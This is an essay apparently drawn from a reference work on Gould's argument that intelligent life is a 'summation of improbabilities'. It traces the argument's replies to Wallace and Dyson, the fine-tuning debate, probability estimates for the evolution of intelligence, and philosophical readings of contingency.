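# Gould's argument that every complex historical outcome, including intelligent life, is improbable

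## Gould's argument and the reasoning it was meant to answer

Stephen Jay Gould (1941–2002) was an American palaeontologist and essayist who argued through much of his career that the history of life could easily have gone another way. In 1983 he published the essay "Mind and Supermind", which he reprinted in 1985 in the collection *The Flamingo's Smile*. The essay is about an old inference that some intelligence must have arranged our universe, because intelligent life could not have arisen in a slightly different one. Gould thought this inference was mistaken and came from a misunderstanding of how history works.

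The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the central passage of Gould's argument in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Gould writes that any complex historical outcome, such as intelligent life on Earth, is "a summation of improbabilities" and therefore becomes "absurdly unlikely". But "something has to happen", he says, and whatever happens will look astonishing to anyone who considers the odds against it. We could pick any outcome and marvel that slightly different laws of nature would have given us a different universe.

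Gould had used an everyday version of the argument four years earlier, in a review for The New York Review of Books. Every conception involves millions of sperm. Had a different one succeeded in 1941, a sister might have been born instead of him, and she might have invented reasons for her own existence. The odds against Gould's conception were enormous, yet nobody supposes that someone arranged it. He existed through contingency, meaning that the outcome depended on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. In the 1983 essay he treated the existence of intelligent life the same way.

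He aimed the essay at two writers, one Victorian by formation and one his own contemporary.

### Wallace's central Sun

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, turned to astronomy at 80. In *Man's Place in the Universe* (Wallace, 1903), he argued that the Earth is almost certainly the only inhabited planet.

Wallace began with the size of the universe. The physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated that ten billion suns in the region he considered would pull on one another strongly enough to make stars move much faster than astronomers observed. Wallace took this as support for a finite system of stars. He drew the Milky Way as a ring about 3,600 light years across, roughly half the width of Kelvin's hypothetical universe. From the Earth, no side of the ring looks clearly nearer than another, so he concluded that the Sun lay close to its middle.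 He placed the Sun in a star cluster there, towards the outer edge of the cluster's dense core and about thirty light years from its centre.

Wallace thought the Sun's position near the centre helped explain how it had stayed hot long enough for life to develop. Geologists thought life had needed far more time than physicists believed a cooling Sun could provide, and in 1903 nobody knew of nuclear fusion. Wallace suggested that matter drifting in from the outer parts of the universe had kept the Sun hot. The supply had to be steady and fairly small, and he argued that the great ring had kept it so by capturing most of the material that would otherwise have rushed inwards. Stars near the centre moved slowly, but those in the ring were so crowded and fast that collisions and near misses would prevent them from holding an even temperature for as long as life needs.

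While finishing the book, Wallace admitted in a letter that he could not show that the Sun had kept a stable position for long enough, and he asked his correspondent to suggest a suitable orbit. In the book, he proposes an orbit around the centre of gravity of the central cluster.

Wallace added local conditions to the cosmic ones. A planet needs the right mass, distance from its star, axial tilt, ratio of water to land, and atmospheric density, and he thought it even needs enough atmospheric dust. Because all of these conditions had to hold together for immense periods, he judged the chances against a second such planet to be "enormously great". His reasoning up to this point resembles Gould's, since both men combine many unlikely conditions and conclude that nobody should expect to see the outcome twice.

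They draw different conclusions. Wallace wrote that so vast and complex a universe "may have been absolutely required" to produce a world fit for life culminating in man. He then gave two explanations for the Earth's uniqueness. He expected most men of science to call it a fortunate coincidence, since a universe that had evolved a little differently might have had a thousand inhabited planets, or none. Others, who hold that mind is superior to matter and distinct from it, would believe that the universe came into existence to produce man. Wallace leaned towards the second explanation. In an earlier article with the same title as the book, he had written that the new astronomy supported the view that the "supreme end and purpose" of the universe was the development of the human soul.

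Mark Twain answered him with a satire, "Was the World Made for Man?", which recounts the history of life as one long and elaborate preparation for human beings. Twain wrote that if the Eiffel Tower stood for the age of the world, the skin of paint on the knob at its summit would stand for humanity's share of that age, and anybody would see that the tower had been built for the paint. Several readers reminded Gould of the piece after his essay appeared, and he added it in a postscript.

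### Dyson's numerical accidents

Gould's second target was the theoretical physicist Freeman Dyson. In "The Argument from Design", an essay in his autobiographical book *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), Dyson collected what he called "numerical accidents", physical quantities whose values happen to suit living things. Gould discusses two of them in his own essay.

The first is the strength of the force that binds atomic nuclei. It is just strong enough to hold a nucleus together against the repulsion between its positively charged protons. If it were weaker, hydrogen would not fuse and there would be no heavy elements. If it were a little stronger, two protons could bind into a "diproton", which does not exist in our universe. In Dyson's account, nearly all the hydrogen would then have formed diprotons, leaving too little for stars that burn slowly over billions of years. Life as we know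 it needs such a star, so the force had to lie within narrow limits.

The second accident is the way matter is arranged. Neighbouring stars in a galaxy like ours are about 30 trillion kilometres apart on average. If they were a tenth as far apart, another star would almost certainly have passed close enough, at some time in the 3.5 billion years since life began on Earth, to drag the Earth out of its orbit and kill everything on it.

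In his 1979 review Gould also mentions a third example, the exclusion principle of quantum mechanics, which prevents two electrons from occupying the same state. Without it, the chemistry that life depends on would collapse. Physicists have since disputed parts of the diproton case, but Gould objected to the inference drawn from the physics, not to the physics itself.

It is hard to say exactly what Dyson inferred. His best-known sentence is that "the universe in some sense must have known that we were coming", and Gould also quotes him as taking the harmony between the universe and the needs of life for a manifestation of the importance of mind. Dyson's conclusion is much weaker. He disclaims any proof of God and says only that the way the universe is built is "consistent with the hypothesis" that it could not work as it does without mind. It is also consistent with a lucky accident. Dyson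 did not have a conventional designer in mind either. In a passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2016), he describes God as a "world soul" of which human beings are small parts, and he grants that the details of the world give no evidence of conscious design.

Dyson had another reason for taking mind seriously, which Gould reported in The New York Review of Books. In quantum theory, as Dyson understood it, nobody can describe atoms and electrons independently of the act of observing them. On this view, mind is part of our account of nature at the smallest scale as well as at the level of human consciousness, and Dyson was willing to suppose that it is present everywhere in between. Gould's reply about improbable outcomes applies only to the inference from the numerical accidents to a mind behind them, not to this argument from quantum theory.

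### Gould's reply

Gould wrote an essay and not a proof, but his reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A complex historical outcome depends on many earlier events or conditions, each of which could have been otherwise, so the probability of exactly that outcome is tiny.
2. Some outcome or other has to occur.
3. Whatever occurs will therefore have had a tiny probability, whether or not it includes intelligent life.
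4. A property that any outcome would have had cannot be a sign that somebody chose the actual one.
5. So the improbability of intelligent life is no sign that a mind arranged the universe to produce it.

Gould states the first two steps more or less outright. He never states the principle that a property common to every outcome cannot be evidence of a choice, though the whole argument depends on it. The principle seems right as a claim about improbability alone. If every possible universe would have been equally improbable, then improbability does not distinguish the universes that a mind might choose from the rest. Some other feature of a universe with life might still do so, and the principle does not cover that possibility.

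Gould also shifts within the passage from history, where one event follows another, to the laws of nature. A mammal evolves through a sequence of events that could have gone differently at many points. As far as anybody knows, the strength of the nuclear force has no such sequence behind it. Any estimate of how probable its value was has to rest on an assumption about the range of values it might have taken, not on adding up accidents. Gould's first step is most secure for historical sequences, but Dyson's examples are about laws and cosmic conditions.

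Gould backed the argument with three further considerations.

Gould asked his readers to imagine the universe full of diprotons that Dyson had described. He asked whether it would be irrational or unworthy of a creating spirit, and whether its existence should persuade us that God resembled hydrogen or merely liked hydrogen nuclei in pairs. By Gould's reasoning, this universe would be just as improbable as ours, and the main difference would be that nobody existed to write about it. The comparison holds between two exact universes but is less secure between kinds of universe. If diprotons form whenever the nuclear force is stronger than some threshold, while long-lived stars need a strength inside a narrow band, then some kind of diproton universe may be much more probable than some kind of universe with life.

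Gould's better point in the diproton passage is about motive. He asked why, if a bodiless mind chose the universe, it would prefer intelligent creatures with bodies to a cosmos of paired protons. He saw no reason to think that every conceivable intelligence must want to see itself embodied. An argument from life to a designer needs a claim about what the designer would be likely to choose, and Dyson's list of accidents does not supply one.

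Gould next pointed out that Wallace and Dyson drew the same conclusion from incompatible pictures of the universe. Wallace's universe was small, with the Sun near its centre, and had room for only one inhabited world. Dyson's contained countless galaxies, and he had no objection to life on many planets. Gould suspected that the argument had survived such a complete change in the facts because of its emotional appeal. An episode from 1903 fits his suspicion well. After critics attacked the astronomy in Wallace's article, Wallace published a reply. The astronomer E. Walter Maunder (1903), in a notice also titled *Man's Place in the Universe*, observed that Wallace had withdrawn most of his astronomical arguments while reasserting the conclusions he had drawn from them.

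Wallace and Dyson drew the same inference from different pictures of the universe. This reveals more about the people who find the inference attractive than about whether it is sound, since a form of argument can fail on the false premises of 1903 and succeed on better ones. The same observation supports a stronger objection, which Gould came close to in his 1979 review. He wrote that on an Earth covered entirely by water, an octopus might be explaining to its children why the eight-legged God had made so perfect a world for cephalopods. Any creature able to look around will find itself in surroundings that suit it, because it could not have lived in others. We should therefore expect to find that we fit our universe, and Wallace and Dyson could each find this in a different one.

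Gould conceded that design was a possible reading of the evidence, and said he would be surprised but not at all displeased if Wallace and Dyson turned out to be right. He objected only when people presented design as following logically from the facts. He praised Wallace for fairly setting out the alternative of coincidence before rejecting it, but accused modern defenders of the inference, including Dyson, of presenting their conclusion as necessary. That is unfair to Dyson, who had written that he claimed only that the evidence was consistent with his view, although his sentence about the universe knowing we were coming does invite the charge.

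### The rival explanations

Philosophers and physicists have continued the dispute since 1983, often in terms Gould did not use. Fine-tuning is the apparent fact that life would be impossible if certain physical constants or initial conditions were slightly different. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (Barnes 2013) describes it as the claim that, among all the possible laws, constants and starting conditions, the set that permits intelligent life to evolve is very small. Despite the word, this definition does not assume a tuner. Bostrom gives the early expansion of the universe as an example. A slightly faster expansion would have left only thin, increasingly dispersed hydrogen gas, and a slightly slower one would have ended in collapse before life could begin. He also calls fine-tuning an empirical assumption, since a future theory might have fewer adjustable quantities, or quantities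 to which life is less sensitive.

There are three competing explanations for why the universe has features that permit life. The chance hypothesis is that there is one universe, and nothing favoured its having such features. The design hypothesis is that a mind or similar principle selected them. Bostrom interprets this broadly enough to include the philosopher John Leslie's suggestion that an ethical principle, with no person behind it, brought the world into being. The multiverse hypothesis is that there are many universes with varying features, so it is not very surprising if some of them permit life. The design and multiverse hypotheses could both be true, but Bostrom points out that someone who knew one was correct would have less reason to accept the other.

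In his essay, Gould weighs chance against design but does not discuss the multiverse. Eighty years earlier, Wallace had written near the end of his book that other universes probably exist, perhaps made of other kinds of matter and obeying other laws, but he did not use them to explain anything.

To compare such hypotheses one needs the idea of likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence on the assumption that a given hypothesis is true. Statisticians write it P(E | H), where E is the evidence and H the hypothesis. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis gives it the higher likelihood, and it does so in proportion to the ratio between the two. A rule known as Bayes' theorem then says how far to shift one's opinion:

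odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the likelihoods

In these terms, Gould was right that a tiny probability settles nothing by itself. If the probability of life is one in a billion under both the chance hypothesis and the design hypothesis, the ratio is one and nobody should change their mind. When Gould asked why a creating mind would prefer life to diprotons, he was in effect asking how probable life is under the design hypothesis. A believer in design can answer him by giving reasons to think that probability is higher. Even then, the odds before the evidence still count, and someone who began by thinking a designer wildly implausible may still think so.

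The remaining term is observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places containing observers can be observed. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, explains the general idea with fish. Catching only fish six inches long or longer is poor evidence that the sea contains no smaller ones if the net would have let them through. Our existence similarly limits what we can observe. We could not have found ourselves in a universe of diprotons, however common such universes might be, and an estimate of how surprising our surroundings are has to take that into account.

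Earman's paper also helps to show that Gould and the physicist Brandon Carter used the name "anthropic principle" for different ideas. Gould used it for the doctrine he was attacking, that the laws of nature had intelligent life built into them from the start. Carter, who coined the phrase, also gave it a weaker version, which says only that our location in the universe must be compatible with our existence as observers, and that we should allow for this when we interpret what we see. Earman regards that version as a special case of an ordinary rule for judging evidence, and as implying no purpose in nature. Gould's remark about the octopus comes quite close to Carter's weaker principle, though he offered it as an objection to Dyson.

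### Two questions

Gould's passage runs together two matters that need different kinds of evidence.

Gould asserted that intelligent life is absurdly unlikely but did not calculate its probability. A long chain of events does not guarantee an improbable ending. A marble dropped into a bowl may bounce in many different ways and still come to rest at the bottom. Fossils, living species and experiments can provide evidence about whether the history of life resembles the marble's path. The answer may also depend on how narrowly one describes the outcome. Gould recognised this in a companion essay on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where he distinguished creatures built like us from intelligence in any sort of body. In an interview with PBS, *Stephen Jay Gould*, he acknowledged that we have only one experiment to study in the history of life. He added that we cannot tell from the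 chemical similarity of living things whether life had to be organised as it is, because we assume they all share a single origin.

The other question is what such an improbability would show if it were real. More fossils would help little here, because the dispute is about reasoning. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, for example, has mocked the idea that any set of values for the universe's physical constants is as unsurprising as any other.

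Knowing how probable intelligent life is does not settle whether a mind was responsible for it. Wallace thought intelligent life so improbable that it could have arisen only once, and he favoured a guiding mind. Gould agreed that any particular history is improbable but saw no need for a guiding mind. Dyson was comfortable with the idea of life on many worlds, which suggests that he did not think it especially unlikely once the right physics was in place, yet something in that physics still made him think of mind. One could also hold that evolution produces intelligence almost everywhere it starts, and believe that no one set the physical constants that allow it to start.

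## How improbability builds up along a history

Gould called intelligent life "a summation of improbabilities", but the arithmetic behind the phrase is multiplication. Suppose that a lineage has to pass through a series of steps to reach some outcome. Write p₁ for the chance that the first step goes the right way, p₂ for the chance that the second does so once the first has, and so on. The chance that the whole series goes the right way is

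P(all n steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step is 90% likely, ten steps leave a 35% chance of reaching the end. A hundred steps leave about 0.00003, and a thousand leave about 10⁻⁴⁶, although no single step was unlikely. (The word "summation" does fit the logarithms of the probabilities, which add up.)

Gould relied on the same arithmetic at the end of his life. Gould (2002), in *The Tree of Earthly Life*, marvelled that life had continued for at least 3.5 billion years without a break. The chance of total extinction at any moment may be tiny, he wrote, but throw the dice billions of times and the process "just has to hit the zero line eventually". That is too strong, because a long history makes an outcome improbable only if the risk at each step is large enough for the number of steps. If the risk was one in a billion each year, life had about a 3% chance of lasting 3.5 billion years,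 but if it was one in a trillion, the chance was above 99%. The risk probably also fell over time, since a catastrophe that could sterilise one pond would not harm microbes in the deep sea and inside rocks.

### What the product leaves out

If you toss a fair coin a hundred times, whatever sequence comes up had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Yet between 40 and 60 of the tosses will be heads about 96% of the time. We can't tell from the number of steps alone whether the evolution of intelligence is more like getting one exact sequence or getting a number of heads in that range.

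How improbable an outcome is depends on how specifically we describe it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Gould never said what he meant by "us" in claiming that we would not appear again. In a passage that Michael Shermer reprints in *Glorious Contingency*, Dennett remarks that if "us" means Steve Gould and Dan Dennett, nobody needs to hear about a mass extinction to see how lucky they are to be alive. He adds that Gould would probably be wrong if the word means air-breathing vertebrates that live on land.

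A broad outcome can also come about by many routes, and its probability is the sum of theirs. About 10²⁹ different sequences of a hundred coin tosses contain exactly fifty heads. Each is as improbable as any other sequence, but together they have a probability of about 8%. Estimating the chance of intelligence from the path our own ancestors took is like concluding that fifty heads is nearly impossible because any one of those sequences is.

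The steps may also affect one another. The formula above allows for this, because each p assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, but multiplying estimates made for each step in isolation does not. If two events each have a 10% chance, the chance of both occurring is 1% if they are unrelated, 10% if the second always follows the first, and zero if the first prevents the second. An article that the Genetic Literacy Project republished as *Is intelligent life a 'once in a universe' likelihood?* (2025) proposes that life and the Earth's surface changed together in a way that made humanlike intelligence more predictable than biologists have generally thought. If so, the later steps were more likely than they look when estimated separately.

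The number of attempts matters too. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt is almost certain to happen in ten million attempts. Attempts can happen on many planets, and repeatedly on one planet over time. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) points out that intelligence might be reachable by many routes even if our species would never evolve again, and that a planet has "millions and millions of chances to find even one".

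### Wallace's million modifications

Wallace tried to put figures on the improbability a year after he published *Man's Place in the Universe*. Wallace (1904), in *An Additional Argument Dependent on the Theory of Evolution*, an appendix to the book's fourth edition, started with the physical conditions for higher life. Suppose there are only fifty, he wrote, with odds of ten to one against each. The combined odds are then a million raised to the eighth power, or 10⁴⁸ to one. (The product is nearer 10⁵⁰.)

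Wallace argued that if each species arises only once, from a single parent species, an unbroken line runs from the first living thing to us. Had any species in the line died out before it changed into the next, or changed in some other way, human beings would never have existed. He put the number of changes at "something like a million distinct modifications", each of which depended on earlier changes in the surroundings. He thought the odds against the same series occurring twice were almost infinite, even on two halves of the Earth with no contact between them.

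This is hard to dispute as a claim about the exact human line. Wallace considered whether a mind equal to ours might have developed in a very different body, and called the idea "quite inadmissible". He said that human mental development had needed an upright posture with free hands, vocal organs capable of speech, and an exceptional brain, and that no other animal had developed our special faculties even to a lower degree. That is some evidence that such minds seldom evolve, but it does not show that no other combination of organs could support one, and Wallace did not try to add up the chances of the other routes. His million modifications therefore apply only to human beings, although he went on to apply his final figure to "man, or an equivalent moral and intellectual being".

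He reached that figure by multiplying physical odds of a million to one by evolutionary odds of a hundred million to one, which gives 10¹⁴ to one. Neither number follows from what he had just written. A few pages earlier, he had put the physical odds at 10⁴⁸ to one. And if a million successive modifications have a joint probability of one in a hundred million, each must have been about 99.998% certain on average, which fits poorly with his description of the process as easily disturbed. He also treated the physical conditions as independent, but a planet's mass affects how much atmosphere and water it can hold, so several of his conditions tend to occur together or not at all.

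The biggest change since 1904 is in the estimated number of planets where intelligence could evolve. Wallace assumed a universe of fewer than ten billion suns, where odds of 10¹⁴ to one against intelligent life on each planet made a second inhabited world very unlikely. In The Conversation in 2019, the palaeontologist Nick Longrich counted more than 100 billion stars in the Milky Way and over a trillion galaxies in the visible universe, with at least as many planets as stars. If every galaxy were the size of ours, there would be about 10²³ planets, and at Wallace's odds roughly a billion of them would have intelligent beings. Most galaxies are smaller than the Milky Way, but even a thousandfold reduction leaves a million such worlds.

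### Ayala's one in 10 to the millionth power

The smallest published estimate is from the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, as reported by the physicist Frank Tipler (2007) in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. Ayala calculated a chance below 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that an intelligent species will evolve on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life. Tipler calculates that if all the matter and energy in the visible universe were made into planets at least as massive as the Earth, there would be only about 10²⁸ of them. Even with that many planets, the expected number of intelligent species would have nearly a million zeros after the decimal point.

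In *The evolution of life on earth and the uniqueness of humankind*, Ayala's answer to whether intelligent beings exist elsewhere is an unequivocal "no", because the improbabilities exceed the number of suitable planets by many orders of magnitude.

Tipler does not reproduce the derivation, saying only that the number depends on the assumption that the genetic changes on which selection works are essentially random. A million steps with a one-in-ten chance each would give exactly 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and it is hard to see how anyone could get so small a figure without multiplying probabilities along one path. In 1972, Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the biologists who joined genetics to Darwin's theory in the 1930s and 1940s, also considered a single path. The historian of science Douglas Vakoch (2013) recounts the argument in *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*. Dobzhansky imagined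 another planet with all the forms of life that the Earth had in the Eocene, the epoch that began about 56 million years ago. He said that for humans to evolve there, the same mutations and the same selection would have to recur in roughly 50,000 genes. That requirement makes a repeat of *Homo sapiens* practically impossible, but it doesn't give a probability for intelligence, which might not need the same changes in the same genes.

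The essay *What Is the Current Science on Intelligent Aliens?*, which quotes Ayala at length, defends very low estimates by arguing that the evolutionary pathways leading to intelligence are negligible in number compared with those leading to other successful adaptations. This may be true, but the pathways are not equally probable, so their number alone does not determine how likely intelligence is. Even if mutation is random, selection makes some results much more likely than others. Dobzhansky himself insisted on this and, according to Vakoch, regarded natural selection as a process that works against chance.

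The number is suspect for another reason as a measure of how hard it is to evolve intelligence. The same kind of calculation would give a comparably tiny probability to a particular species of beetle, since each species has its own long line of ancestors, but nobody concludes from this that beetles in general were nearly impossible.

### Seven innovations at one per cent

Longrich's own estimate is better designed than either of these because it uses seven broad innovations instead of a million exact changes: the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. If each has a 10% chance of evolving, intelligence appears on one habitable world in 10 million, and if each has a 1% chance, on one in 100 trillion.

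Longrich offers these percentages for the sake of argument, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. At 50% each, the result would be one world in 128. He chooses low values because each innovation seems to have happened only once on Earth, and because several took billions of years to appear. The delays are separate evidence, but uniqueness alone is weaker evidence than he suggests, since an innovation may happen only once because the first organisms to have it leave no room for others to evolve it. *The Log Log Prior* argues more generally that intelligence being unique on Earth is "about equally compatible" with a probability of 0.01, of 10⁻¹⁰ or of something much smaller. If the chance per planet is small at all, almost every planet where somebody can ask the question will have produced intelligence just once. The observation is therefore nearly as likely under any of these values,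 and we can't use it to tell which is right.

Longrich accounts for dependence between the steps. Fish had to evolve bones before their descendants could crawl onto land, complex animals needed complex cells, and complex cells needed the oxygen that photosynthesis made. If 1% is the chance of each innovation on a world that already has the earlier ones, multiplying the probabilities is correct. It is unclear, however, whether every innovation on the list is necessary for intelligence. For instance, an intelligent animal without a bony skeleton might evolve in the sea. Removing skeletons from the list would raise the final probability a hundredfold.

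The conclusion also depends on how much of the universe we consider. With odds of one in 100 trillion, we should expect to be alone in the Milky Way even if every star in it had a habitable planet. But if one planet in a million is habitable, Longrich's star counts give about 10¹⁷ habitable worlds in the visible universe, and about a thousand of them should have produced intelligence. For us to be the only intelligent life there, habitable planets would have to be about a thousand times rarer, or the odds at each step lower than 1%.

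### Humanoids, and intelligence in some other body

In a 1964 *Science* article, "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the best-known statement of the case against finding creatures like us on other worlds. Simpson accepted that the chemical building blocks of life probably form throughout the universe but, according to Vakoch, denied that advanced life was likely to follow. Simpson argued that the fossil record showed no central line leading steadily from single-celled organisms to man. Every existing species, including man, would have been different if the starting point or any later stage in the history of organisms and their environments had been different. "If the causal chain had been different," he wrote, "*Homo sapiens* would not exist."

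Simpson was nearly as pessimistic about intelligence in other forms. He thought it extremely improbable that the accessible universe contained any beings similar enough to us for a real exchange of thoughts, though he presented this as an opinion. He called the search for such beings a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history", in a passage reproduced on daviddarling.info. Ernst Mayr, another architect of modern evolutionary theory, later listed eight conditions for the success of such a search and judged six of them highly improbable, according to Counterbalance. A successful search is a narrower outcome than the evolution of intelligence, because a species could be highly intelligent and never build a radio.

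Gould took up the question in "SETI and the Wisdom of Casey Stengel", which follows "Mind and Supermind" in *The Flamingo's Smile*. SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which at the time meant scanning the sky with radio telescopes. Tipler had argued that the search was hopeless and that all the leading experts on evolution agreed with him. Gould replied that he could name at least four respectable evolutionists, including himself, who had signed a petition in favour of SETI.

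Gould objected mainly that Tipler had confused two claims. The specific claim is that creatures built like humans, with two eyes at the front, a nose between them and a brain behind, would evolve again or elsewhere. The general claim is that intelligence in some bodily form would. Gould wrote that all evolutionists who had considered the subject carefully rejected the specific claim, and he enthusiastically agreed with them. They disagreed about the general claim, which evolutionary theory did not settle.

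The title refers to Stengel, a baseball manager whose critics attacked him for picking a particular catcher of modest ability. Stengel replied that a team without a catcher will have a lot of passed balls. He answered a complaint about one catcher with a point about catchers in general. Gould thought Tipler had made the reverse substitution, treating the improbability of humanoids as if it showed that intelligence is improbable.

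Gould gave two reasons for thinking that no complex species would evolve twice. First, mass extinctions redirect the history of life for reasons that have little to do with what came before. Mammals had spent their first 100 million years as small animals in a world of dinosaurs, and Gould thought they would have stayed small if an asteroid or comet had not struck the Earth 65 million years ago. Second, each species descends from a chain of thousands of others, whose adaptations served some local purpose and only later proved useful for something else. Most fish had fins that could not support an animal's weight on land, and their descendants never walked. Our fish ancestors had an unusual fin with a strong central axis of bone, which evolved for life in the water but happened to be able to support that weight.

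Both reasons concern particular histories, so they bear most directly on the specific claim. Gould looked to convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, for the general claim. Flight had evolved several times, in animals with very different wings. Conscious intelligence had evolved only once, but he did not think this showed that it was too complex or too dependent on its history to evolve again. He thought it might evolve in another form on another world as readily as flight had on ours. David Darling's *Gould, Stephen Jay (1941–2002)* quotes him as saying that he could not extend his argument against human bodies evolving elsewhere to deny that "intelligence in some form might pervade the universe".

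Gould understated how strongly Wallace questioned the general claim. He wrote that Wallace and Simpson had both questioned it much more mildly, and only as a personal opinion. That description fits Simpson, but Wallace had called the suggestion of a human mind in a different animal form "wholly valueless".

### What changed in *Wonderful Life*

Four years after the collection appeared, Gould published *Wonderful Life* (1989), about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils more than 500 million years old. The book made famous a thought experiment he called replaying life's tape. We imagine rewinding the tape to some time and place in the past, erasing everything that actually happened, and letting it run again to see whether the result resembles the original. If every replay resembled the real history, we would have to conclude that what happened more or less had to happen.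 Gould expected the replays to differ radically. From an identical start in the days of the Burgess Shale, he wrote, the chance becomes "vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence would grace the replay".

This sentence covers any intelligence like ours, with or without two eyes and a nose, so it goes beyond the specific claim. Later in the book, Gould more narrowly doubts that "anything like *Homo sapiens*" would evolve again in a million replays. Shermer defends him against Dennett by saying that Gould meant our species, "no more, no less". Only the later sentence supports that reading.

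Darling treats the SETI essay and *Wonderful Life* as expressing a single view, and the two can be reconciled. The essay is about the whole universe, whereas the book is about one planet, replayed once. Intelligence could have a one-in-a-billion chance on each replay of the Earth and still exist on a great many worlds. Gould's pessimism about our own planet was not new in 1989 either, since he had already written in the essay that without the impact there would be no conscious intelligence on Earth. In the book, however, he extended to intelligence the confidence he had earlier reserved for bodies, and he no longer said that intelligence of another kind might be common elsewhere.

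Gould's position changed more clearly in a later interview with PBS. He called intelligence accidental because it had appeared in only one species in four and a half billion years, in an order of mammals with fewer than 200 species. He said other lineages would have evolved it if it were such an obvious advantage and easy to achieve. In the SETI essay, he had refused to draw a strong conclusion from the same fact. The later argument is reasonable evidence that intelligence is not easy to evolve, but it cannot distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from a vanishingly small one, for the reason *The Log Log Prior* gives.

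Gould did not think every step was improbable. In *Wonderful Life* he suspected that the origin of life on Earth was "virtually inevitable", given the chemistry of the early oceans and atmosphere and the physics of self-organising systems. Longrich counts the origin of life as the first of his seven unlikely innovations, but on Gould's view it should barely lower the combined probability.

### What contingency can mean

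Philosophers have debated the replay partly because Gould used "contingency" for more than one idea. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, John Beatty (2006) separates two of them. In what he calls the unpredictability version, evolution can start from the same ancestors in the same environment and reach different outcomes. Mutations occur at random, and their order can matter. A change may help a population that has already acquired another useful change, but be useless to one that hasn't.

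In the causal-dependence version, different starting points lead to different outcomes. Beatty contrasts this with a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest in the same place wherever it starts. Whales and fish both lack legs for much the same adaptive reasons. But whales descend from four-legged animals, and natural selection has not completely removed their pelvis. Their ancestors' anatomy limited the variations that selection could later work on.

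Beatty describes a notion that combines the two versions, in which earlier states are necessary for an outcome, or close to necessary, but not sufficient. Gould's argument about *Pikaia*, a member of the Burgess fauna and an early relative of the vertebrates, has this structure. Without *Pikaia* or something like it, there might have been no vertebrates, but its survival did not guarantee that people would ever evolve.

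In 1997 the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed treating contingency as a matter of degree. An outcome is contingent to the extent that small changes in the conditions would have prevented it, and necessary to the extent that it would have happened anyway. On her account, how contingent an outcome is depends on how it is described. The date on which a particular match starts a forest fire may be highly contingent, even if the summer is so dry that some fire is nearly necessary.

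Other philosophers have since asked where the contingency comes from. Derek Turner argued that Gould was chiefly interested in chance at the level of whole species, where survival can resemble a lottery because it does not favour the species with better adaptations. A laboratory population that evolves differently after a random mutation does not test that idea. Alison McConwell and Adrian Currie (2017) argued more generally that Gould needs contingency from a particular source, such as the sorting of species, that the theory of change within populations does not cover. Without such a source, showing that life could have turned out otherwise is not enough to support his argument that natural selection alone cannot explain the large-scale history of life. Russell Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) asks how robust different kinds of outcome are, and allows that animal body plans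 may be much more accidental than the evolution of minds.

These distinctions matter for Gould's probability claim because causal dependence alone does not make an outcome improbable. The last domino in a row depends on every domino before it, yet it is almost certain to fall once someone has pushed the first. Unpredictability does not make an outcome improbable either, since nobody can predict a coin toss but heads has a probability of one half. For intelligence to be absurdly unlikely, history must have had real alternatives at many points, those alternatives must have carried most of the probability, and very few of them can have led to intelligence by another route. Wallace and Simpson established that intelligence depended on a chain of earlier events, but they did much less to show that other routes to it were closed.

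### Whether the claim survives determinism

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, a replay from an identical start must give an identical result, so human intelligence would be certain to appear again, as the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers points out in *Replaying the Tape of Life*. He suggests three ways to rescue the thought experiment. We can deny determinism and appeal to quantum mechanics, although he doubts that quantum effects matter much to events as large as an asteroid impact. We can change the starting point too slightly for any human to notice. Or we can ask how plausible human intelligence would have seemed to an observer with limited knowledge, such as an alien astronomer seeing light that left the Earth in the age of the dinosaurs.

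Gould sometimes specified an identical starting point for the replay, but elsewhere he wrote "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", which calls for a changed one. He sounded like a determinist when, in a definition that Shermer quotes, he denied that contingency meant randomness, since each event in a sequence had to arise from those before it. Beatty argues in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, that Gould nevertheless believed in real chance. He cites, among other evidence, a passage in Gould's last major book in which Gould complains about undergraduates who insisted that chance is only another name for ignorance. Beatty also thinks that altering the starting point misses the purpose of the experiment. To learn whether *Pikaia* survived by luck, we have to start before the extinctions and let them happen again. Removing *Pikaia* by hand would only show what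 depended on its survival.

The improbability claim can hold even if history is deterministic. A tossed coin obeys mechanical laws, so someone who knew its exact speed and spin could predict how it would land. We still give heads a probability of one half, because tiny differences in the toss change the result, and about half of the tosses a person might make end in heads. A determinist can treat the history of life in the same way, by asking what share of all the states of the early Earth that fit some general description would lead to intelligence. That share could be minute even though the actual state was bound to produce us.

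This solution requires us to choose the range of starting states and decide how much weight each deserves. An outcome may have a very different probability in a replay that begins with every animal of the Burgess Shale in place than in one that begins with only a warm ocean. For some events, we have a fair idea of what the range should be. Shermer remarks that astronomers on Mars could have calculated in advance exactly where the asteroid would hit the Earth 65 million years ago, so in that sense the impact was settled long before it happened. But the Earth moves through its own diameter in about seven minutes, and an asteroid that reached the same point a quarter of an hour later would probably have missed.

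## What the fossil record shows about chance survival

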